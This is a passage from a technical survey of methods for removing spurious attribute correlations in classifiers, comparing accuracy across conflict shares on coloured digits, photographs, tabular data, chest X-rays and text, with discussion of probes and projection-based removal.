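| 2% | 62.3% | 80.5% | 18 | 30.2% | 49.4% | 19 |
| 1% | 50.3% | 74.0% | 24 | 22.7% | 41.4% | 19 |
| 0.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 28 | 17.9% | 31.7% | 14 |

On digits, LfF's lead grows as the correlation gets stronger, but on photographs it peaks when 1–2% of examples break the correlation and shrinks at 0.5%. LfF's own accuracy falls on both as the correlation gets stronger, and at 0.5% it misclassifies over a third of the digits and two thirds of the photographs.

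Group DRO uses the colour labels, which identify every conflicting digit, yet it scored 1 to 4 points below LfF at each share. The difficulty of finding conflicting digits therefore can't be the only reason accuracy falls.

### Why the biased network has to be very biased

LfF has no attribute labels, so it can identify conflicting images only by the biased network's loss. This works only if that network learns the colour but not the digit. When Nam and colleagues trained the biased network with the ordinary loss at a 1% conflict share, LfF scored 49.9%, no better than the baseline. A network trained this way also learns something about the digits' shapes, so its loss doesn't clearly separate conflicting images from the others.

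The biased network learns about shape from the conflicting images. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, tested this by removing images from the biased network's training data while still training the second network on the full data. They used coloured digits, pictures of dogs and cats, and BFFHQ, a set of portraits in which most of the women are young and most of the men are old. The label in BFFHQ is age and the attribute is sex. Conflicting images made up 1% of the full data.

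| Aligned images kept | Conflicting images kept | Conflict share for the biased network | Digits | Faces | Dogs and cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1% | 58.5% | 62.1% | 53.1% |
| 100% | 60% | 0.6% | 73.9% | 74.0% | 71.0% |
| 100% | 20% | 0.2% | 81.6% | 79.4% | 79.2% |
| 60% | 20% | 0.3% | 75.8% | 75.9% | 63.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 1% | 63.2% | 69.1% | 60.8% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the biased network needs few conflicting images and many aligned ones. The ratio of the two explains most of the pattern. On all three datasets, results are worst in the two settings where 1% of images are conflicting and best in the setting where 0.2% are. A stronger correlation thus makes conflicting images easier to find but leaves fewer for the second network to learn from.

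BiasEnsemble briefly trains five biased networks from different random starts. It then removes every image that most of the five fail to classify with at least 99% confidence, and trains LfF's biased network on the rest. This left 1.4% of the conflicting images in the digit data and about 24% in the face data. On digits, BiasEnsemble improved on plain LfF by 6.2 points at a 0.5% share of conflicting images, but by only 0.4 points at 5%. On faces, the improvement was smallest at 0.5% (2.2 points) and largest at 2% (7.2 points).

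### How precisely a method can find conflicting examples

Jung, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, measured the detection step directly, over a much wider range of shares. Self-influence estimates how much a network's loss on a training image would rise if that image were missing from the training set. The estimate is

$$\nabla \ell^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell,$$

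where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on the image and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. A typical image scores low, because similar images would teach the network to classify it anyway. A conflicting image has few others like it and should score high, provided the network relies on the attribute. Jung and colleagues therefore compute the score after only five passes through the data, using LfF's bias-amplifying loss.

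They select the 100 highest-scoring images in each of the ten classes, repeat this from three random starts, and keep the images that all three runs select. A short round of further training on this set, with the remaining images at a tenth of the weight, then corrects the biased network. Precision is the fraction of selected images that really are conflicting. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, which has about 45,000 training images in their version, the results were:

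| Conflict share | Conflicting images | Precision, one run | Highest possible, one run | Precision, all three runs agree | Images in the agreed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 225 | 13% | 23% | 46% | 202 |
| 1% | 450 | 25% | 45% | 68% | 267 |
| 2% | 900 | 47% | 90% | 86% | 388 |
| 5% | 2,250 | 76% | 100% | 97% | 430 |
| 20% | 9,000 | 97% | 100% | 99.9% | 452 |
| 30% | 13,500 | 98% | 100% | 99.9% | 281 |
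| 50% | 22,500 | 91% | 100% | 98% | 145 |
| 70% | 31,500 | 81% | 100% | 86% | 142 |

Precision falls at both ends of the range, for different reasons. At 0.5%, much of the fall comes from the selection rule. One run always picks 1,000 images, but only about 225 are conflicting, so even a perfect detector could reach only 23% precision. Requiring three runs to agree raises precision, but the agreed set still contains about 92 conflicting images and 110 aligned ones, so a method that emphasises this set gives extra weight to more aligned images than conflicting ones.

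Jung and colleagues also ran a version that removes this limit by selecting exactly as many images as there are conflicting ones. Precision was then 38% at a 0.5% share, 50% at 2%, 60% at 5% and 72% at 50%. Detection on these photographs gets harder as conflicting examples become rare, but much less steeply than the fixed-quota results suggest. On coloured digits, precision instead fell from 92% at a 0.5% share to 44% at 5%, probably because digits are easy, so with more conflicting images the network starts to learn their shapes within the first five passes.

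When the share of conflicting images is high, the attribute predicts the label too weakly for the network to become strongly biased. Precision is also less informative, because at a 70% share, picking images at random would already give 70% precision. The detector's 86% is only 16 points higher than that, while its 46% at a 0.5% share is about 90 times the precision of random picks.

### How rankings change along the sweep

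The same study reports balanced accuracy on Corrupted CIFAR-10 across the whole range. SelecMix, one of the stronger methods in the comparison, blends pairs of images to produce training examples that weaken the correlation.

| Conflict share | Baseline | LfF | SelecMix | SelecMix, then self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20.5% | 25.3% | 37.6% | 38.7% |
| 1% | 24.9% | 31.2% | 40.1% | 46.2% |
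| 2% | 29.0% | 38.6% | 47.5% | 52.7% |
| 5% | 40.2% | 46.2% | 54.9% | 59.7% |
| 20% | 59.5% | 59.8% | 62.1% | 66.7% |
| 30% | 65.6% | 60.6% | 62.2% | 64.5% |
| 50% | 71.3% | 60.4% | 62.5% | 66.5% |
| 70% | 74.9% | 62.5% | 66.2% | 70.0% |
| 90% (no correlation) | 76.0% | 63.4% | 65.8% | 69.3% |

The baseline has the lowest accuracy when up to 20% of examples break the correlation, and the highest from 30% onwards. LfF's advantage over the baseline is largest at 2%, at almost 10 points, and drops to about 5 at 0.5%. Without any correlation, LfF is 13 points less accurate than the baseline. Some of the accuracy lost under weak bias is due to settings chosen for strong bias. When Jung and colleagues applied their correction to the baseline and selected 2,000 images per class instead of 100, accuracy at a 30% share was 71.3%, well above the baseline alone.

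The ranking of methods also changes within the usual range of shares. On coloured digits in the same study, LfF had the highest accuracy of six existing debiasing methods when 0.5% of examples broke the correlation, at 89.1% against the baseline's 71.8%. When 2% did, it had the lowest of the six, at 85.7% against the baseline's 93.9%. LfF's results at 2% varied a lot between runs, so its exact rank there is uncertain. On the faces that Lee and colleagues used, LfF beat the baseline by 9.6 points at 0.5% and trailed it by 3.1 points at 5%.

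Comparisons between papers are less reliable. At a 0.5% share, the baseline scores 35% on coloured digits in the original sweep and 72% in the sweep by Jung and colleagues, who used a deeper, convolutional network. Lee and colleagues report the best test accuracy reached during training, which favours methods whose accuracy fluctuates, whereas Jung and colleagues report the accuracy from the final pass through the data.

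In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, LNL and EnD, which use attribute labels, hardly helped: their accuracy stayed within 2.5 points of the baseline on both digits and faces at every share from 5% to 0.5%. Li and colleagues had found clear gains for both methods under moderate bias, on coloured digits with a varying spread of colour. Whether a method appears to work can therefore depend on the test bed, even when the digits are the same.

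The gap between recent methods can also depend on the share of examples that break the correlation. On digits whose foreground and background colours are both misleading, the method in *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* beats BAdd by 0.5 points at a 10% share, 2.5 at 5% and 5.1 at 1%. Someone who tested only at 10% would probably call it a tie.

### The share and the number of conflicting examples

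In the original Colored MNIST, a 0.5% share of examples that break the correlation amounts to about 300 images. A later version with 55,000 training images has 249, or about 25 per digit. In an ordinary sweep, the share and the number of these examples fall together, so the sweep can't show which of them matters.

Arora and Mazumder (2023), in *Hybrid Sample Synthesis-based Debiasing of Classifier in Limited Data Setting*, trained on reduced datasets, which makes it possible to separate the two. Their results on coloured digits include two pairs with equal numbers of conflicting images:

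| Conflicting images | Total images | Conflict share | Baseline | LfF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3,000 | 1% | 39.5% | 43.7% |
| 30 | 600 | 5% | 47.5% | 52.3% |
| 60 | 3,000 | 2% | 43.7% | 56.6% |
| 60 | 1,200 | 5% | 57.0% | 65.6% |
| 150 | 3,000 | 5% | 58.7% | 68.8% |

With 30 conflicting images, the smaller training set gives better results, by 8 points for the baseline and almost 9 for LfF. The larger set's 2,400 extra images, nearly all aligned, make results worse, which is direct evidence that the share of conflicting images matters. Their number matters too. At a fixed share of 5%, going from 30 conflicting images to 150 raises the baseline by 11 points and LfF by 16, though some of that improvement may come from the increase in total dataset size.

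Dataset size at a fixed share has a larger effect on Corrupted CIFAR-10. With all the data and a 5% share, Arora and Mazumder report 41.3% for the baseline and 58.8% for LfF. With a tenth of the data at the same share, they report 30.8% and 32.2%, so LfF's advantage shrinks from 17.5 points to 1.3. Having too few examples can explain this loss, but the conflict between accuracy and independence cannot, because H(Y|A) is the same in both datasets.

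The small dataset has 250 conflicting photographs, as many as the full dataset has at a 0.5% share. Nam and colleagues obtained 17.4% for the baseline and 34.1% for LfF on the full dataset at that share. LfF scores about the same at either share, while the baseline is 13 points worse at the lower one. This suggests that larger weights can make up for a low share of conflicting photographs but not for a small number of them. The two papers used different networks, though, and LfF also benefits from a higher share on the digits.

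Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, provide a comparison within a single study, on coloured digits with a 0.5% conflict share. They trained an ordinary network, with equal total weight for each class, on different subsets of the data:

| Training data | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 56.6% | 76.0% |
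| A random tenth | 1.8% | 24.8% |
| A random tenth, balanced using group labels | 71.7% | 87.6% |
| A tenth selected by their method | 83.4% | 91.8% |

Keeping a random tenth of the training data leaves the share of conflicting images at about 0.5% but removes nine in ten of them, and accuracy on the worst group falls almost to zero. The selection method first trains a biased network, then a second network that learns what the first one misses. It keeps images with a high average loss in the biased network and fills the rest of the subset with aligned images, chosen by how hard their digits are for the second network. Most of the discarded images are aligned, so the share of conflicting images rises sharply, and training on the selected tenth gives better results than training on all the data.

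Fazla and Hashemi also prove a result in which only the share appears. In a simplified model of a very wide network, the attribute dominates early training if

$$\beta_{\text{attribute}}\,(1-2\varepsilon) > \beta_{\text{label}},$$

where each β measures how strong a feature is in the input. The factor 1 − 2ε is 0.90 at a 5% share and 0.99 at 0.5%, so the condition barely changes over the usual range. It can explain why networks start with the colour, but not why their final accuracy differs so much between 5% and 0.5%.

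Compressing a dataset can produce the same shortage. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Bias in Dataset Distillation*, compressed a set of coloured digits with a 5% conflict share to ten synthetic images per digit. The colour bias lowered accuracy by about 4 points in ordinary training and by more than 50 after compression. Ten randomly chosen images of a digit would all be aligned about 60% of the time, since 0.95^10 is about 0.6. Cui and colleagues also attribute the loss to colour being easy to learn. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, however, compression reduced the accuracy lost to the bias.

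The evidence therefore suggests that both the share and the number of examples that break the correlation matter. A low share makes ordinary training favour the attribute, and a small number limits what a method can learn even after it corrects for the share. Papers that report only the share leave out information needed to predict how well a method will do on another dataset.

### Below 0.5%

*BAdd* tests the lowest nonzero share in these sweeps, 0.1%. If it uses all 60,000 MNIST training images, about 60 of them break the correlation, or about six per digit.

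The paper also proposes a reason why ordinary training gets stuck. Once the network classifies the aligned images well by their colour, most of the remaining loss comes from conflicting ones. A step that reduces this loss makes the network rely less on colour, which raises its loss on the far more numerous aligned images. The next batch then pushes it back towards colour. The problem gets worse as conflicting images become rarer, because more batches contain none. In random batches of 256, the size Nam and colleagues used, 28% contain no conflicting image when such images make up 0.5% of the data, and 77% contain none when they make up 0.1%.

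BAdd prevents the push back towards colour by supplying colour separately. Just before the final layer, it adds features from a network trained to recognise colour to the main network's features. The aligned images then keep a low loss whatever the main network does, so the main network can learn mainly from the conflicting images. After training, BAdd removes the added features and retrains the final layer without them. The method explicitly assumes that some conflicting images exist. Without any, the added features would be enough to fit the whole training set, and training would not push the main network to learn the digits.

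Methods that balance groups by weighting need even larger weights with ten classes than with two. De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, leave a trained network's weights unchanged and learn which of its neurons to remove. They balance the training loss over C classes and equally many attribute values, which gives each conflicting example

$$\frac{(C-1)(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

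times the weight of an aligned one. For ten classes the ratio is 171 at a 5% share, 1,791 at 0.5% and 8,991 at 0.1%, nine times as large as for two classes.

### Tests with no conflicting examples

Seo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *BiasEdit*, did include a training set with no conflicting images, and they report better results there than earlier methods achieved. BiasEdit works in three steps:

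1. A pretrained vision-language model lists keywords for each image, such as "woman" or "glasses".
2. For each class, the method looks for keywords that make the class more likely and picks the one with the highest mutual information with it.
3. A pretrained image editor makes two new versions of each image, one with a different attribute and one with a different label. A young woman becomes a young man in one and an old woman in the other.

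The extra information comes partly from the pretrained models and partly from the name of the label. When age and sex coincide perfectly, age keywords and sex keywords predict the class equally well. BiasEdit can distinguish them because it excludes keywords that describe the label, so someone has to specify beforehand that the label is age.

The procedure may also overcorrect. With two classes and no conflicting images at the start, both edited versions of every image are conflicting. If all the edits succeed, two thirds of the images in the final training set are conflicting, which reverses the original correlation.

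## Tests of whether the attribute was removed, on text, tabular data and chest X-rays

When 10% of balanced binary data is bias-conflicting, a classifier whose predictions are independent of the attribute can be right at most 60% of the time on data with the same correlation. Methods meant to produce this independence often do better than that at moderate correlations. Balanced test sets explain some of this, because the same classifier can reach 78% on them. The other likely reason is that the methods seldom remove the attribute.

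To check whether the attribute was removed, researchers freeze the trained network and train a new classifier, called a probe, to predict the attribute from the representation Z. They often score the probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

A score above 0.5 doesn't mean that the network relies on the attribute. If Z recorded only the correct label, the best probe would still score

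$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|\pi_1 - \pi_0|,$$

where π₁ and π₀ are the base rates in the two groups. At a 10% conflict share, that is 0.90. A score near 0.5 can also mislead, because a stronger probe may find what a weaker one missed.

### Tabular data with widened base-rate gaps

Parikh and colleagues used probes on five tabular datasets. To strengthen the correlation, they deleted half or three quarters of the positive examples in the group where positives were already rarer. In the Dutch census data, for example, the label is a high-level occupation and the attribute is sex. In the original training data, 33% of women and 62% of men are positive, and the deletions lower the women's share to 20% or 11%. These correlations are moderate, since even the 51-point gap between 11% and 62% corresponds to a conflict share of about 24% in the balanced case.

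The removal method, fair normalizing flows, models how each group's data are distributed and learns representations in which the groups overlap. One version aims for marginal invariance and matches the groups overall, while the other aims for class-conditional invariance and matches them within each label. Parikh and colleagues then trained several probes (logistic regression, boosted trees and small neural networks) on separate data and reported the best score. With half of the positive women deleted from the Dutch data, the strongest settings gave these results:

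| Method | Task AUROC | Probe AUROC | Probe AUROC within a label | Gap in positive predictions | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Marginal invariance | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Class-conditional invariance | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

The equalized-odds gap measures how much true and false positive rates differ between groups. Marginal invariance removed nearly all information about sex overall, but sex became slightly easier to recover among people with the same label. When base rates differ between the sexes, their representations can match overall only if men and women with the same label are represented differently.

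Parikh and colleagues attribute the loss of task AUROC to the parity theorem, but judging by their figures, the theorem probably explains only part of it. On the original Dutch data, where the base-rate gap is only 29 points, marginal invariance also had a task AUROC of 0.71, and the two groups' error rates summed to 0.70, although the theorem's lower bound is only about 0.29. In another experiment, on the data with half of the positive women deleted, they matched just the predicted scores across the groups instead of the whole representation. This achieved the same parity with an AUROC of 0.81, so about half of the loss came from requiring more than parity.

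Marginal invariance lowered task AUROC on all five tabular datasets, by 0.07 to 0.19. It widened the equalized-odds gap on four of them but narrowed it from 0.15 to 0.11 on COMPAS, where the label is reoffending within two years and the attribute is race. The gap depends heavily on the decision threshold. On the Adult income data, marginal invariance had a gap of 0.40 at the threshold that best separated the labels on validation data, but 0.06 at a threshold of 0.5. Few people of either sex get a positive prediction at 0.5, so the rates for men and women can't differ much.

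Class-conditional invariance kept task AUROC within 0.03 of the baseline on every tabular dataset and narrowed the equalized-odds gap on four. On the exception, Communities and Crime, the gap rose from 0.20 to 0.28. The label in that dataset is whether a community's violent crime rate is above the median, and the attribute is whether its Black population share is. Parikh and colleagues cite the small number of examples in one group, but the increase could also be noise, since the standard deviation between training runs was 0.16.

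The other class-conditional results are also uncertain, because an appendix table of the three individual training runs does not match the averages. On Adult, the average equalized-odds gap is 0.08, but the individual runs have gaps of 0.41, 0.41 and 0.48, all worse than the baseline's 0.28. On the Dutch data, the runs have gaps of 0.06 or 0.07, slightly above the baseline's 0.05, and task AUROCs of 0.86 or 0.87. The baseline and marginal results match, so the appendix may list a different configuration of the class-conditional method. The method's apparent advantage in fairness is therefore less certain than its advantage in accuracy.

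Deleting three quarters of the positives changed task AUROC little but widened the equalized-odds gap. On COMPAS, marginal invariance kept an AUROC of 0.64, but its gap rose from 0.11 to 0.20. Class-conditional invariance had an AUROC of 0.70, and its gap rose from 0.04 to 0.09. On Adult, class-conditional invariance kept an AUROC of 0.86, but its gap rose from 0.08 to 0.20. The within-label probe still scored only 0.55 there, so approximate invariance did not guarantee similar error rates.

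Parikh and colleagues also trained models on data with equal base rates and tested them on data with increasingly unequal ones. With marginal invariance, the gap in positive predictions grew from 0.02 to 0.19. With class-conditional invariance, that gap grew from 0.01 to 0.32, while the equalized-odds gap stayed small, as the theory predicts (0.05 at first and 0.03 at the end).

These experiments are all classification tasks with simulated changes in base rates, and Parikh and colleagues stress that the methods achieved only approximate invariance. In the main comparisons, the test data have the same correlation as the training data, so the accuracy losses can't be compared directly with results from most image studies, which use balanced tests.

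### Chest X-rays

The image experiments use CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, with sex as the attribute. The labels are edema, meaning fluid in the lungs, and cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Parikh and colleagues deleted half of the positive images of women. The table shows the best probe scores for both X-ray tasks and, for comparison, for the tabular datasets with the same deletion. The column for the correct label alone follows from the formula above and the published base rates:

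| Dataset | Correct label alone | Baseline | Marginal invariance | Class-conditional invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Dutch | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| COMPAS | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Edema | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

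The probe can predict sex almost perfectly from the baseline's representation of an X-ray, which holds far more information about sex than the diagnosis requires. On the Dutch and Communities and Crime data, the label alone accounts for most of what the probe can recover about the protected attribute. Removing attribute information beyond what the label carries need not reduce accuracy, so much more can be removed from the X-ray representations without harm.

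Even at the strongest setting, marginal invariance left sex easier to recover from the X-ray representations than from the correct diagnosis. It lowered task AUROC by only about 0.01, partly because the removal was incomplete and partly because the base rates of the diagnoses differ little between the sexes. For edema, the gap is about 10 percentage points, so exact parity would only require the two groups' error rates to sum to at least 0.10, and a network with an AUROC of 0.84 already makes more errors than that.

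Adversarial training removed even less. Probes still recovered sex with an average AUROC of about 0.95 across eight adversary strengths and five random starts. For edema, the adversarially trained network had an equalized-odds gap of 0.03, compared with 0.10 for the baseline in the main experiment, and a task AUROC of 0.84. A method can therefore make a classifier appear fairer while leaving nearly all of the attribute in its representation.

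Parikh and colleagues suggest that this explains earlier successes, because a weak or failed attempt at removal may act as regularisation, reducing reliance on the attribute without the drawbacks of full removal. This fits the X-ray results, but it is still a hypothesis about the earlier studies. Testing it would require probing the networks from those studies and checking whether their improvement disappears as removal becomes more complete.

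An exploratory comparison on edema tested 51 settings of many methods, with one training run each. Only 16 met the criterion for near-chance probes. One of these gave every patient the same output, and six changed only the final score, not the representation. The other nine had a lower task AUROC than the ordinary network's 0.84. Obliviator, for instance, brought the probes down to 0.50–0.51 but lowered task AUROC to about 0.75. After LEACE, which removes linear information about an attribute, probes could still recover the attribute at 0.96. Applying LEACE to randomly generated nonlinear features brought linear probes close to chance, but nonlinear probes still scored 0.83 to 0.91. Parikh and colleagues warn that a single run on one task does not show a general limitation of any of these methods.

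### Repeated linear projection on text

On text, a common approach is to edit the representation after training. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, which works as follows for a binary attribute:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the attribute from the representation z. The probe has a direction ŵ, scaled to length one, and classifies by how far z extends along it.
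2. Remove that part of every representation:

$$z' = z - (\hat w \cdot z)\,\hat w.$$

3. Train a new linear probe on the edited representations, remove its direction too, and repeat until linear probes do no better than always guessing the more common group.
4. Retrain the last layer of the task classifier on the result.

Each round makes the latest probe useless, but other directions may still carry information about the attribute, so the method needs many rounds. On word vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network trained on the edited vectors still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues say they designed the method to remove only linear information.

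They also ran a sweep on tweets with equal numbers of happy and sad examples, half in African American English and half in Standard American English. The label is sentiment and the attribute is dialect, which stands in for race. In the unbalanced conditions, the happy tweets are mostly African American English and the sad ones mostly Standard American English. Converted to conflict shares, the results are:

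| Conflict share | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | True-positive gap before | True-positive gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 78% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 81% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 20% | 84% | 67% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The true-positive gap is the difference between the dialects in how often the classifier recognises a given sentiment. Projection reduces this gap at every correlation, but lowers accuracy by 15 to 17 points at the two strongest correlations. Only part of this drop reflects lost information about sentiment. The original classifier becomes more accurate as the correlation rises, which suggests that dialect helps it on the test tweets too. A classifier that ignored dialect would probably stay near 76%, the original's accuracy when there is no correlation. At a 20% conflict share, roughly 8 of the 17 lost points could therefore come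 from no longer using dialect, and the other 9 from damage to the features that carry sentiment.

The parity theorem doesn't require that damage. In this experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each probe only on tweets with one randomly chosen sentiment, so the procedure is meant to remove dialect within each label. A perfect sentiment classifier could in principle satisfy this condition. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of the correlation, because the results depend on the number of rounds. More rounds reduce the gap further but also lower accuracy further, and Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the number they chose was somewhat arbitrary.

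The method did less harm to accuracy on a set of real biographies, where the label is one of 28 professions and the attribute is gender. With features from BERT, a pretrained language model, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2% and the average true-positive gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095. With simple word counts, accuracy rose from 78.2% to 80.1% while the gap fell from 0.203 to 0.124. Partial removal can therefore improve both measures at the correlations in this dataset.

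### How projection damages the features needed for the task

The damage arises because a probe for the attribute can also use task features. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when separate attribute features predict the attribute perfectly. If the task features also indicate the correct attribute value for the examples closest to the probe's boundary, giving them some weight widens the margin, so a max-margin probe will use both kinds of feature.

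Suppose a representation has two coordinates, one for profession and one for gender. A probe for gender should use only the gender coordinate, but the correlation tilts it to the direction (0.6, 0.8), where 0.6 is the weight on profession. After one projection, the profession coordinate becomes

$$0.64 \times \text{profession} - 0.48 \times \text{gender}.$$

After the projection, two people who each had a profession coordinate of 1, but gender coordinates of −2 and 2, have profession coordinates of 1.60 and −0.32. A classifier that predicts profession from the sign of this coordinate gave both people the same prediction before the projection and gives them different ones after it, so its predictions now depend on gender when they previously did not. The projection has also reduced the representation to a single dimension, so projecting out that direction as well would leave nothing. Larger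 representations take more rounds of projection to reduce to nothing.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers that did not use the attribute, because their training examples all had the same attribute value. A good removal method should leave such classifiers unchanged. They measured correlation by κ, the fraction of examples in which the binary label and the binary attribute agree, so the conflict share is 1 − κ. In their synthetic dataset, the label is whether a sentence contains a number word such as "fifteen", and the attribute is the sentence's length.

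Accuracy on the synthetic task eventually fell to 50% at every value of κ, and it fell sooner when the correlation was stronger. Since this happened even at κ = 0.5, where label and attribute are uncorrelated, the correlation speeds up the damage but isn't its only cause. Three real datasets showed a similar pattern:

| Dataset | Label | Attribute | Accuracy after repeated projection |
|---|---|---|---|
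| MultiNLI | whether one sentence contradicts another | negation words | chance at every κ above 0.5 |
| Twitter-PAN16 | whether a tweet mentions another user | author's gender | below 60% at every κ above 0.5 |
| Twitter-AAE | sentiment | author's race | below 60% at every κ above 0.5 |

On the synthetic task with a 20% conflict share, stopping the projections when task accuracy started to fall preserved accuracy but left a classifier that relied more on the attribute. Accuracy started to fall around the seventh projection. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any removal.

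These experiments keep the task classifier frozen, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues retrained the last layer. Retraining can recover some accuracy if the information is still there. The proof also concerns probes trained on data in which label and attribute correlate. Training each probe on examples that share a label, as in the tweet experiment, removes that correlation. But this requires conflicting examples, because without them all the examples with a given label are in the same dialect.

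Using fewer projections can also limit the damage. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes removing only the direction between the average representations of the two groups. In word vectors, this single projection removed about as much linear information on gender as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the rest of the representation less.

If the label correlates with the attribute, though, the group averages also differ in the task features. Consider balanced data with one task feature t and one attribute feature a, both exactly ±1. The difference between the group averages has components in the ratio 1 − 2ε to 1, and projecting it out leaves a quantity proportional to

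$$t - (1-2\varepsilon)\,a = \begin{cases} 2\varepsilon\, t & \text{for aligned examples}\\ (2-2\varepsilon)\, t & \text{for conflicting examples.}\end{cases}$$

At ε = 0.5%, the signal for aligned examples is 199 times weaker than for conflicting ones. A classifier could still recover the label from noiseless features, but a little noise would obscure it for almost the whole dataset. When the correlation is perfect, the projection reduces the signal to zero for every training example.

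*Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to avoid repeatedly losing dimensions by following the gradients of nonlinear probes instead of removing one fixed direction for all examples. This method also targets information that a linear probe would miss, but it does not by itself prevent a nonlinear probe from using task features to predict the attribute.

### What an adversary's accuracy can hide

Adversarial training has a related problem: at a 10% conflict share, an adversary can reach 90% accuracy whether the representation records only the correct label or still contains attribute features. Kumar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, using the attribute can leave the adversary's accuracy unchanged while giving the task classifier a wider margin. Training can then favor a representation that uses the attribute over a clean one.

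To measure reliance on the attribute more directly, they compared accuracy on conflicting examples with that of a clean classifier:

$$\text{spuriousness} = \left|1 - \frac{\text{accuracy on conflicting examples}}{\text{clean classifier's accuracy on them}}\right|.$$

A spuriousness score of zero means the classifier does as well as the clean one. On MultiNLI, adversarial training lowered this score at every correlation tested but left it well above zero. The adversary's accuracy stopped falling at a level that tracked κ, as one would expect even from a clean representation. On the other three datasets, adversarial training did not significantly reduce the score. On the synthetic task it raised the score, which was zero with ordinary training.

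### Language models fine-tuned at different strengths

Large language models can also learn misleading correlations during post-training, when developers adapt a pretrained model to follow instructions. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared three post-training methods on synthetic tasks with 10% and 90% spurious correlation in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers, direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to favour the better of two answers, and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses separate judgements of whether each answer is desirable.

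Performance often, but not always, fell at the higher level of spurious correlation. DPO and KTO were relatively robust on mathematical reasoning, while supervised fine-tuning did better on complex, context-heavy tasks. None of the three is designed to remove an attribute, so the study mainly shows that the effect of a spurious correlation depends on the task and the training objective. The study tested only two correlation strengths, so it can't show at what strength the methods fail or what happens between 90% and a perfect correlation, where the image methods lose most of their advantage.

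## Experiments that add data or labels from outside the biased set

If hair colour and sex coincide in every training photograph, nothing in the training set shows which of the two is the label. Several groups have therefore tried to supply the missing information with photographs labelled only for sex, unlabelled photographs together with a few labels, generated images, and networks pretrained on other data.

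### Attribute labels on outside data

Li and colleagues define a universal distribution as a joint distribution q of inputs, labels and attributes in which each of the three has the same overall distribution as in the biased data, but H_q(Y|A) > 0. They prove that a method can remove the attribute completely and still predict the label as well as possible only if such a distribution exists. This follows from their information bound, which rules out doing both when H(Y|A) = 0.

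The condition is necessary but far from sufficient. Any label that varies has a universal distribution, because one can draw the input, label and attribute independently, which gives H_q(Y|A) = H(Y). Such data would pair photographs with random labels, and a network would learn nothing from it. The definition is also too strict in one respect. A collection that includes blond men can't have the same distribution of photographs as one without any, so the outside photographs in the experiments don't strictly satisfy it. In practice, a method needs real examples that go against the correlation between label and attribute, and a way to learn from them.

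If the outside examples had both labels, they would simply be ordinary training data. Li and colleagues assume that they have only attribute labels, which are cheaper to collect because one set of sex labels can serve every task on faces. Their method, an adversarial filter, produces a version of each image without the attribute:

1. An encoder compresses the image x into a code z, with a penalty on the estimated I(Z;A).
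2. A decoder turns the code and an attribute value back into an image. With the true value, it should reproduce the original. With a neutral value, such as one fixed colour for all digits or equal probabilities for the two sexes, it produces the filtered image.
3. Another network estimates the attribute from the decoder's images. It should find the true value in the reconstruction and the neutral value in the filtered image.
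4. A critic compares filtered images with real ones, and training pushes the filter to make them hard to tell apart.

The encoder and decoder minimise

$$L = L_{\text{critic}} + \lambda_{\text{mi}} L_{\text{mi}} + \lambda_{\text{pred}} L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_{\text{rec}} L_{\text{rec}},$$

where the terms correspond to the critic, the penalty on the code, the attribute estimates and the reconstruction. Li and colleagues then filter the biased training set and train an ordinary classifier on the result.

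On the biased set alone, hair colour reveals sex perfectly, so the penalty on the code discourages both equally. Once the filter also trains on faces that include blond men, hair reveals less about sex and the filter can keep more of it. These are the accuracies after training the classifier without any conflicting examples:

| Dataset | Data for training the filter | Balanced | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
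| CelebA | no filter (baseline) | 66.1% | 33.9% |
| CelebA | biased set only | 66.3% | 32.2% |
| CelebA | biased set and FFHQ photographs | 71.5% | 47.2% |
| CelebA | biased set and generated faces | 71.4% | 48.1% |
| Adult | no filter (baseline) | 50.6% | 1.2% |
| Adult | biased set only | 50.1% | 0.6% |
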